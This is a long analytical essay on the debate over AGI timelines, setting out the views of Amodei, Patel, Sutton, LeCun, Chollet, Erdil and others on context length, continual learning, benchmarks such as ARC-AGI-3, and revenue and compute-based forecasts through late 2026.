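A rough estimate of how much context the argument needs can be based on how much a person could read in six months. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, and someone who read the whole time at 250 words a minute would read 15.6 million words, or about 21 million tokens. This is within the range of 10 million to 100 million tokens that Patel mentioned for six months' learning. The estimate could be too low, because employees also watch, listen and try things out, or too high, because nobody reads all day and most of what people read at work is forgettable. Patel noted that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens with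 GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, a factor of 64 in three years, and that growth then slowed. Going from one million tokens to 21 million would take a smaller increase, a factor of 21.

### The coding agent and the new employee

Amodei's argument is strongest for coding, because the model can read the codebase that a new engineer needs months to learn. He said that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seldom complain that it hasn't spent a year at their company, and that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write any code. If the inability to learn on the job were the main obstacle, he would expect to hear about it from programmers.

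Patel objected that software is a special case because a codebase is an external memory, with a nearly complete record of earlier employees' work, and few other jobs have one. Amodei replied that Patel was conceding the principle that reading replaces months on the job wherever the information exists in a form the model can read.

People still disagree about how much of other jobs has been written down, or could be. Patel's video editors are a useful test. Their old cuts and the audience's comments exist, but there may be no record of why Patel disliked a particular opening, or of the three versions he rejected in conversation. A company that wanted to automate the job could start recording such things, but it would need to do so for months before the record was useful. Some of an editor's judgement may also never have been put into words.

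### Reliability, context and the missing feedback

In March 2024 Patel and Douglas disagreed about why agents hadn't taken off. Patel suggested that models couldn't keep working on a long task. Douglas thought the limit was "nines of reliability", meaning the number of nines in a success rate such as 99.9%, and that context hadn't been the obstacle so far. Patel objected that long tasks are hard because errors build up over many steps. Douglas agreed, but thought larger models would solve this by succeeding more often at each step.

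The arithmetic shows why this made him optimistic.

| Success rate per step | Steps the agent can complete with even odds of no error |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 |
| 99% | About 69 |
| 99.9% | About 693 |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the feasible task about ten times longer. A modest improvement in the model can therefore look like a sudden new ability to work on its own. The calculation assumes that every error is fatal, so an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the figures in the table.

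By May 2025 Douglas had changed his mind and said reliability was "probably not what's limiting them". He now named a lack of context, difficulty with changes across many files, and tasks that require exploration. Bricken still thought reliability was the limit. Douglas's revised view makes context more important to the case, but a larger window would meet only part of his concern, because an agent can't read what it has to discover by trying things. He said the clearest dividing line was whether a model could get good feedback on a task.

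At the time, models handled memory by keeping notes in text and rereading them later. Douglas was also unsure whether these notes and raw intelligence would be enough, or whether a model would have to update its weights for each user. He said that labs had so far explored only notes.

Douglas and Bricken argued that even if models generalised poorly and algorithms stopped improving, companies could collect data on white-collar jobs and train models on them one by one, because the wages at stake would easily justify the cost. Douglas therefore thought a "drop-in white collar worker" was very likely within two years, or by May 2027, and "almost overdetermined" within five. The argument rests on a commercial assumption instead of a scientific one, which makes it considerably more robust, but it also supports a weaker conclusion. A system built this way could do the jobs its developers had prepared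 it for, but it might need the same preparation for the next one, and each job would still need some way of scoring the work.

Some of their nearer-term predictions can now be checked. Douglas expected that by May 2026 software agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of quite competent independent work. The best time horizons in September 2026 were about three hours at an 80% success rate and more than 16 hours at 50%. These results support the prediction of a couple of hours, but they support a full day only if failing half the time is acceptable.

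He was just as confident about computer use, and said he would be extremely surprised if agents weren't at least somewhat dependable at it within a year. In February 2026 Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months, but he still named unreliable computer use as one obstacle to deployment. Progress has been fast, but slower than in software. Douglas had said this pattern might only mean labs were giving software priority.

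### Betker's sum of parts

James Betker reached a similar date by a different method, without mentioning context length. His June 2024 blog post, *General Intelligence (2024)*, divides AGI into components and estimates how long each will take. He was very likely at OpenAI when he wrote it, since he announced his job there in *I've joined OpenAI* (2022) and OpenAI credited him as a research collaborator in *New ChatGPT Images is here* (December 2025).

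He defines a general intelligence as an agent that can repeat this cycle coherently over long periods. The agent starts with an objective, thinks of ways to pursue it and picks the best. It then acts, compares the result with what it expected, and revises its plan. It has to adapt and keep going, but it doesn't have to succeed, since some objectives are too hard for anyone.

The cycle needs a world model, which gives quick and fairly accurate expectations, and Betker thought existing models were probably good enough. It also needs slow, deliberate reasoning, which he put two to three years away. Embodiment, the ability to perceive and act in the natural world, would take one to two years and could be developed in parallel with reasoning. Integrating the parts would take another one to two years, for a total of three to five. He leaned towards three, which would be June 2027, and allowed a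 few more years to convince sceptics such as Gary Marcus.

A sum like this can make a forecast look safer than it is, even when each estimate in it is convincing. If each of the three unfinished steps independently has an 80% chance of being on time, the chance that all three are on time is 0.8³, or about 51%.

The calculation is a little unfair to Betker, because embodiment could run about a year late without delaying his overall schedule, and fast progress on reasoning could make up for slow integration. But his list may be incomplete. His agent is supposed to update its world model from what it observes, and he says improvement through reasoning and real-world experience is something "we haven't really seen in AI yet". He considers it achievable but allots no time to it. If it is a fourth step with the same 80% chance, the combined probability falls to 41%.

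| Component | When Betker expected it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Probably sufficient by June 2024 | No agreed test of what is sufficient |
| Reasoning | June 2026 to June 2027 | Arrived early in maths and code; consistency still disputed |
| Embodiment | June 2025 to June 2026 | Late for robots; further along for computer use |
| Integration | June 2027 to June 2029 | Not yet due |

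Betker's clear success is in reasoning. OpenAI's o1 was in use by the start of 2025, and within a year of Betker's post, Douglas said that RL could bring models to expert human performance wherever the feedback was good enough. It is less certain that this is the general-purpose reasoning Betker's cycle requires, because Demis Hassabis still listed consistent reasoning as an unsolved problem in April 2026.

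Embodiment has progressed more slowly. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2020, partly because it had too little data to train robots, and began rebuilding the team in January 2025. In 2026 it was still hiring hardware engineers, and its near-term plan was for robots to help specialists build infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. More encouragingly, *Leaving 1X* (2026), a roboticist's account of departing from the robot maker 1X, reports that video models "generalize surprisingly well" and learn from data not very different from what a robot needs. This is still some way from the physical agent Betker expected by mid-2026. Most recent definitions of AGI drop the physical requirement, however, and if computer use counts instead, this component looks partly complete.

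The forecast as a whole hasn't failed. Embodiment could arrive as late as mid-2027 if integration takes two years, or mid-2028 if it takes one, and still leave time for AGI by June 2029. His preferred date of June 2027 now looks difficult by his own definition, because it leaves about six months for both robots to catch up and integration to be completed.

### The premises that carry the conclusion

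Longer context is less central to these arguments than the public debate suggests. Betker doesn't mention it in his forecast, and the plan to train models on one job after another could succeed without much of it. Amodei's argument depends on it most. Context can replace months on the job only if nearly everything an employee learns exists in a form the model can read, and the model uses it as well as the employee would. People who think continual learning is indispensable doubt that both conditions can be met.

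All versions of the case depend on feedback, because RL needs a way to tell good work from bad. Either success at tasks that are easy to check has to carry over to other tasks, or companies have to find usable ways to score those other tasks. Amodei says Anthropic already sees substantial carry-over, but this is the one technical point on which he still has some doubt, even over ten years.

They also depend on spending. In March 2024 Patel and his guests worked from a guess that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train. Douglas thought private companies could plausibly pay for runs of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, while a trillion-dollar run might need a national consortium. That leaves three tenfold increases, or four with government help, so if each yields a similar improvement, only a few such improvements remain. Better algorithms also make training cheaper. Bricken said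 that by the time the Chinese company DeepSeek released its much-admired cheap model, nine months after Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic could have retrained Sonnet for about the $5 million that DeepSeek advertised.

Even so, computing power can't keep growing at its recent rate for long, because chips, electricity and eventually the size of the economy will limit it. Douglas accepts that AGI is therefore most likely to arrive while computing power is still growing quickly, and that if it hasn't arrived by about 2030, the chance of it arriving in any given year goes down after that.

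## The case that current methods lack a way to learn

Many critics of the forecasts that AGI is a few years away accept that models will keep improving with more training. They doubt that this improvement will lead to AGI, because they think current methods lack an ability that people use all the time, though they disagree about what that ability is.

Dwarkesh Patel's version of this argument bears most directly on the dispute over context. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he wrote that he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten on short text tasks such as tidying automatic transcripts. His video editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves, but he could improve a model's work only by rewriting its instructions.

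He compared this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to a new student, who has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. The comparison slightly understates what models can do, since they can already edit text when they start an editing job. But an experienced editor also knows a good deal that is hard to write down.

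Patel found that models learn within a session. When he co-writes an essay with one, its early suggestions are bad, so he rewrites the text himself, and after about four paragraphs the model starts making good suggestions. It loses this feel for his style when the session ends. Claude Code compresses long sessions into summaries to preserve such knowledge. Patel says that afterward it would often undo a hard-won improvement they had made together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

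Patel and Amodei agree that models learn in context, but disagree about whether that learning can last for months and cover things nobody wrote down. A context window long enough to hold the full history would have kept the explanation that was lost, but it wouldn't help with preferences Patel had never expressed.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, questioned whether current methods are missing anything fundamental. In a reply to the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what RL does. He said models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a bit of RL would probably solve Patel's podcast problem, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product.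 If he is right, scale and engineering could close the gap without a fundamentally new method.

### Skills built one at a time

Patel had already objected to practice environments for individual office programs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he pointed to the labs' spending on them and argued that most of this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

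He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who likened the practice to expert systems, older programs whose makers coded specialists' knowledge by hand. Labs now spend billions of dollars paying doctors and other experts to write examples of their reasoning. Millidge said this had moved him slightly towards expecting AGI later.

Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that." Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist would have another small task the next day. Building a training process for each such task would take more work than it saved,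 while a person can learn it from a colleague's explanation.

A supporter of longer context could answer that the model needs no further training. The biologist could put a few dozen labelled slides from her own laboratory into its context and ask it to label more. This is a fair test of both views, since the model would be doing what a new technician would do with the same material. But the model would have to succeed at many small tasks like this one, because Patel's claim is about the hundred or so judgements a person makes in a working day.

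Labs could spend money on environments that train specific skills even if they expected a general learner soon. A company that expects one in 2029 still needs something to sell in 2026. It is also cheaper to train a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately, as Patel accepts for browsers and similar tools. He considered the reply that labs are building these environments to create an automated AI researcher, which would then invent the missing method. He answered that an AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so the labs must expect their models to generalise poorly. But the labs might be teaching models to make slides because customers will pay for that skill.

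By June 2026 Patel had a more specific account of where RL works. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he asked why computer use had improved more slowly than coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. One reason he gave was that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning many copies of a model can attempt it at once from an identical starting point. A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a piece of software, but they can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Building realistic copies of websites takes a lot of labour.

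Most events in a job are even harder to repeat. An employee who loses a client through a badly judged email has only that one example to learn from. If RL needs many attempts where people need one, it will fall furthest behind them in work that depends on particular clients and colleagues.

### Training, evolution and users' complaints

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while labs train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. The comparison is reasonable for language, but it overstates the gap in total information because it leaves out most of what a person sees and touches.

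Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. He describes the study in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Ilya Sutskever made a similar point in November 2025, when he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever agreed with Patel about continual learning.

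Amodei answers this by comparing training with evolution. He told Patel that the puzzle about data probably doesn't matter, and that treating RL differently from pretraining is a "red herring", since both need far more examples than a person does.

The comparison with evolution explains pretraining better than it explains training on office software. Evolution might account for a child's readiness to learn a language, but it can't have taught anyone to use Excel. At most it gave people the ability to learn Excel quickly, which Patel says models lack. One could test Amodei's claim that practice on varied tasks carries over to new ones by giving a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar program and comparing how many attempts each needs.

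Amodei's other reply was that users of Claude Code seldom complain about its inability to learn on the job. Greenblatt had made a similar point in June 2025, when he thought something other than this inability was holding models back on most useful tasks. He thought coding agents mostly failed because they were bad at acting as agents or were confused. He conceded that Patel's podcast work might be an exception.

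This is useful evidence about coding, but few other jobs have a written record as complete as a codebase. The list of complaints also comes only from current users, so it leaves out any firms that gave up on the product because the model never learned how they work. And if agents stop getting confused, their failure to remember last month's mistakes may become the main complaint.

Patel said models still couldn't match his editors in November 2026. In his words, GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". This is one employer's judgement about one job, and nobody has published a controlled comparison.

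### Sutton on learning from experience

Rich Sutton helped create reinforcement learning, but he objects to how the labs use it. A lab trains a model with it for a period, then fixes the weights and releases the model. Sutton wants agents that keep learning from their own experience for as long as they operate. He and his former student Khurram Javed have co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build them.

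Their reasoning rests on what they call the "big world hypothesis", which Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises. The world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation that the agent has to keep correcting. This is a stronger claim than Patel's. A model that learned Patel's preferences through a very long context window could satisfy him, but Sutton thinks any store of knowledge humans prepare in advance will be too small.

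One well-known technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it trains on new material. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a variant of the usual training procedure that keeps resetting a small share of the network's least useful units so that the network stays able to learn. It would be much harder to show that this works in a model the size of GPT-6 and leaves all its existing skills intact.

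Sutton would be proved wrong if a model with fixed weights, using only its context and notes, kept up with people for a year in a workplace where the tools, colleagues and goals kept changing. Nobody reported such a result in 2026. Nobody showed a continual learner that outperformed the best language models at general work either, which would have been strong evidence for him.

Sutton and Javed's narrower claim that synthetic data, meaning training data that models generate, is "a big mistake" looks weaker. Patel and Han found that better ways of producing it were among the main improvements in pretraining datasets. Synthetic data has clearly been useful, though it could still fail to keep up with a changing world. Sutton's estimate that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence can't be tested, because he gives no way to measure the other three quarters.

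### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the problem is what language models learn to predict. He thinks an intelligent agent needs a world model that predicts the results of its actions, so it can compare plans before choosing one. Such a model should ignore details that nobody could predict. Someone about to knock a glass off a table expects it to fall and probably break, without knowing the shape of any fragment. LeCun doubts that predicting text can produce this kind of understanding. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

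An AI system could meet Patel's standard and still fail LeCun's, for example if it learned an editor's job perfectly but couldn't load a dishwasher. Robots are therefore the clearest test. Patel points out in his December essay that people can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is already good enough for useful work. Developers still have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry. A system built on a language model would be evidence against LeCun's view if it could do housework in an unfamiliar kitchen after about as much practice as a person needs. No such system had appeared by early December 2026.

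The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 show how much a system can achieve without meeting LeCun's standard. They don't settle whether he is right, because mathematics doesn't require knowing how physical objects behave. Most definitions of AGI in this dispute cover only work done at a computer, so LeCun could be right about robots and Amodei's forecast could still come true.

### Chollet and ARC-AGI-3

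François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, meaning how much ability a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge, on tasks its makers didn't prepare it for. A system that plays chess well after a billion games is skilled, but less intelligent than one that plays equally well after a hundred. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that Chollet said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years.

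Chollet's claim has been tested most directly, because he created a series of benchmarks for it. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning, and a good score requires doing so in about as few moves as a person needs. People can solve all of the games.

| System | Date in 2026 | Score |
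|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard software | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's context management | September | 99.9% |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published these results in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models. The 99.9% score came from the same model on the same day, but with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in context.

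Within six months, newer results showed that the scores of March 2026 did not prove that language models can't adapt to new situations. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of what the model had already seen, which better handling of context could fix without changing the weights.

The result is weaker evidence of general learning. Small games are easy to copy, replay and score, so Patel would expect RL to make fast progress on them. The foundation keeps its test games private, but a lab can still train on thousands of similar games. The score also counts only moves within a game, not the trillions of tokens the model was trained on beforehand, whereas Chollet's definition includes prior experience. Patel said in late November that the ability to master a new video game quickly is still one of the main differences between people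 and AI. A full-length commercial game, with limits on both playing time and training on similar games, would be a better test of that claim.

### Karpathy's list

Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away because agents had several faults with no single cause. They weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, couldn't use computers well and didn't remember what people told them. The Dwarkesh Podcast subtitled the interview "The problems are tractable, but they're still difficult". Karpathy expected researchers to solve the problems one by one, so progress on any of them counts against his timeline, but refuting his whole objection would take progress on all of them.

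Part of this case was soon out of date. Karpathy was writing about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, but in December agents were writing about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He said coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". They still made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, failed to ask for clarification, and wrote a thousand lines where a hundred would do. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* adds that he thought agents still needed human judgement, taste and direction.

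Other AI experts also changed their minds over the same months as Karpathy, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), though he says models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team to build a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026) reports. By October he was writing that a small group of professionals felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", while most saw only a modest benefit, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

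Memory has changed much less. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026) describes how developers still handle it by storing many text files and inserting the relevant ones into the model's context. The results can be clumsy. Claude's memory, for example, often brings up something irrelevant at the end of an answer. Karpathy badly underestimated how soon coding agents would become useful, but the problem on his list that matters most to Patel remained a year later.

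### The AAAI survey

Critics most often cite a figure from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Voss reports that the survey covered 475 AI researchers and appeared in March 2025, and that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" (the AAAI report's wording) was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

That wording leaves open whether "current approaches" includes RL on language models, which was only just becoming a large part of training, and whether researchers may add anything along the way. Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, so he could consistently have answered "unlikely" while forecasting AGI within five years. A large majority of the respondents doubted that scaling alone would be enough, but the survey gives no date for AGI and came before all the results of 2026.

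### The same diagnosis with different dates

Hassabis agrees with Patel about much of what current methods lack, but he expects researchers to fill those gaps soon and still forecasts AGI for 2028 or 2029.

Patel's June 2025 essay gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. In a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, agreed with most of the essay but put the same milestone at the end of 2028 because they expected AI to speed up AI research. In an example from a reply to the December essay, continual learning needs another five to 15 years of research at the current pace, or one to three years if AI makes that research five times faster.

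In December 2025 Patel rejected this argument. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build AGI, and he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. By 13 November 2026 he had changed his mind. Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030. He still thinks current models can't learn a job as people do, but he now thinks AI research, like mathematics, offers enough measurable results for models to become very good at it anyway, and that they could then find the missing learning method themselves.

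## The case that broad automation will take longer

Patel's forecast for 2030 assumes that AI can take over AI research well before it can do most other jobs. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil explained why he doubts this. He wrote it while working at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. He has since joined Google DeepMind, so this longer forecast now also comes from inside a leading lab.

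In April 2025, Erdil gave a median forecast of around 2045 for the full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance by 2035. He told Patel the same month that he meant "literally everything" people can do remotely. He considers this forecast aggressive by most people's standards, and he expects the economy to grow much faster once AI has automated a large part of it.

### What revenue implies

Forecasts of AGI within a few years usually extend a trend, and Erdil asks which trend they should use. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI could take over. Extrapolating the share of US income that goes to workers would put full automation a century or more away. He thinks revenue is the most reliable guide, particularly Nvidia's, because its customers include the labs, the big technology companies and other buyers of AI chips.

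His estimate has three steps:

1. US workers receive about 60% of national income, and people whose jobs can be done from home earn 46% of all wages. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so the world figure would be roughly $30 trillion. Erdil lowers it to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.
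3. If Nvidia's revenue keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it reaches $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his preferred projection, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 1.4 years and the third takes two, so seven doublings take about 26 years instead of the seven years they would take at a constant growth rate.

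Nvidia's revenue growth hadn't slowed by mid-2026. Fortune reported in August that quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, to $96.2 billion. That is about $385 billion a year, a little under six doublings from Erdil's threshold. At one doubling a year, Nvidia would reach the threshold in 2032. With the slowdown Erdil expects, it would take until the first half of the 2040s.

The weak point in Erdil's estimate is the $20 trillion threshold, which assumes that buyers will, at least at first, pay as much for AI as they now pay people. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the wages, full automation would bring in only $2 trillion. At its recent growth rate, Nvidia would reach that level in about two and a half years, close to Amodei's dates.

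### Enough computing for a workforce

Erdil expects them to be expensive because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy. Evolution has had a very long time to make the brain efficient at movement and everyday situations, but it never optimised it for arithmetic. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks with many steps. He expects AI to become slower and more expensive as people ask it to do work that takes many steps, uses images or requires long context.

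Erdil therefore assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. He puts a brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹, or about four million brains' worth. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the total in 20 years would be about 10²⁶. That is around ten times the capacity of all human brains combined, and Erdil thinks it is reasonable to expect AI to do more of the world's work than people at that point.

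The same kind of reasoning can produce a much earlier date. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 put the brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second and predicted human-level AI for 2029. His estimate for the brain was ten times higher than Erdil's, which on its own would make his date later. But he was predicting when a computer could match a person, while Erdil is estimating when there will be enough chips to replace a workforce, which could be many years later.

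Erdil also considers the objection that AI workers will be more productive than people, because a company can train one model and run many copies, and would use scarce chips to replace its best-paid staff first. He replies that AI companies already have these advantages and earn little from them. In April 2025 the industry made about $10,000 a year for each top-end Nvidia chip or its equivalent, roughly the world's economic output per person. That figure had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, though the models had improved greatly.

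### Why he doubts that AI research comes first

None of this would delay AGI much if AI could rapidly improve itself using existing chips. In this scenario, which forecasters call a software-only singularity, AI systems find ways to get more out of the same computing power, the improved systems find further gains, and progress keeps speeding up.

Erdil gave three reasons to doubt that automating AI research first would speed up broad automation. A researcher's job is as messy as other remote work, so AI is unlikely to master it much earlier. Research also needs experiments, which use computing power and data, and a million extra researchers would soon be waiting for both. Finally, many of the best software improvements work only at large scale, so researchers might stop finding them if computing power stopped growing.

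He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for several months while the amount of computing power no more than doubled. He thought a wider acceleration was much more plausible, but only after AI had automated enough of the economy to produce chips and data faster too. In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion about self-improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

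### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Erdil debated the question with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, in Patel's (2026) episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November. Erdil's median for full automation was now 2040. Patel said their main disagreement was over the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at "10-20%" and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

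Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects this to greatly speed up progress, and he expects current weaknesses, including models' need for so much data, to disappear along the way. Erdil doubts that the evidence so far justifies much confidence in such a feedback loop.

Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion within about two years is consistent with his median 14 years away because he is combining two very different futures. Suppose that an explosion before 2029 would bring full automation soon afterwards. That accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points that a 2040 median requires, so slower routes have to account for the other 30. If no early explosion happens, which has an 80% chance, the chance of full automation by 2040 is 30 out of 80, or about 38%, so the median in that case is later than 2040. If the chance is spread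 evenly over the years from 2029, that median falls around 2044.

This also means that Erdil's forecast should move later if 2029 arrives without an explosion, even if nothing else surprises him.

Kokotajlo's median date falls before 2029 and Erdil's is more than a decade later, which makes their disagreement look larger than it is. Most of that gap could come from a difference of 30 to 40 percentage points in the probability they give to one event. Both men told Patel that the difference in their probabilities was not huge.

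Erdil has also moved much further than Kokotajlo. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, they gave medians for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said 2027 and Erdil said 2063. Erdil's date has moved 23 years earlier in three years. His newer forecast is for full automation, which is at least as demanding, so the difference in wording can't explain the change. His estimate of the chance of an explosion has also risen, from about 10% over a decade to 10–20% over three years, though he described the event somewhat differently each time.

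Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 will provide an early check. Kokotajlo considers superintelligence only slightly more likely than not, so a miss would count only modestly against him. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and control robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at about human speed. Patel and LeCun have claimed, in different forms, that current AI can't pick up a new game or cope with physical work. Those claims would be weaker if AI could do both things Erdil expects, though most jobs would still not be automated.

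### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the effects of AI will take decades to arrive even if the technology improves quickly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly.

They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. A better model speeds up only the first. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors but gained little, because their buildings were designed around a single engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rearranged their factories around the production line and changed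 how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan expects companies to find that they can't simply substitute AI for a worker either.

Learning is also slower when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because losing a game harms no one, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because a crash can kill someone. A system can pass its tests and still fail in use. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That information was available in the test data, but it came too late to be useful for a real patient.

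Early usage figures fit the argument. In August 2024, 40% of US adults said they used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and don't cover the agents of 2026.

Most of this argument is about when AI will automate work across the economy, not when labs will develop AGI, so it could be right even if Amodei's forecast is too. But Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with him about capability. In a joint article with the *AI 2027* team in Asterisk Magazine, they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both sides agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade.

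One argument that broad automation will take longer is that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each sector, or even each company. Another is that people will move to work that AI can't do, which changes what counts as economically valuable and keeps moving AGI further away. A definition of AGI can avoid this second problem by using a fixed standard, as the Forecasting Research Institute does when it compares AI with how professionals performed in 2025.

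Narayanan and Kapoor's claim has become more conditional. Their 2025 essay argued that AI's effects would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. That September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) repeated that the argument would hold if AI began to improve itself. But in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. This is a significant concession because the shortest forecasts depend on such a discontinuity.

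Narayanan still thinks that no achievement in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. In September, responding to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads, he predicted that even automating every task in most office jobs wouldn't cause an abrupt change. He argued that people can hand a task to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it, but someone still has to do the harder-to-define work between tasks. He would worry more about a fully closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people.

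The economist Luis Garicano accepts more of the labs' case but still expects slower growth than they do. In Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he said AI was probably as big as the industrial revolution, but that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. For example, if a drug takes ten years to develop and six of them are clinical trials, it would still take six years even if AI did everything else instantly. He also said that employment had not fallen among translators, whom AI was supposed to replace first, but Narayanan and Kapoor count them among the few groups that have lost many jobs.

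### Amodei's reply

Amodei told Patel that adoption would be "extremely fast, but not instant", and much faster than for any earlier technology. His main evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. It rose by another few billion in January 2026, but he expected growth to slow somewhat during the year. He also said that large banks and drug companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new tools, though many months later than start-ups.

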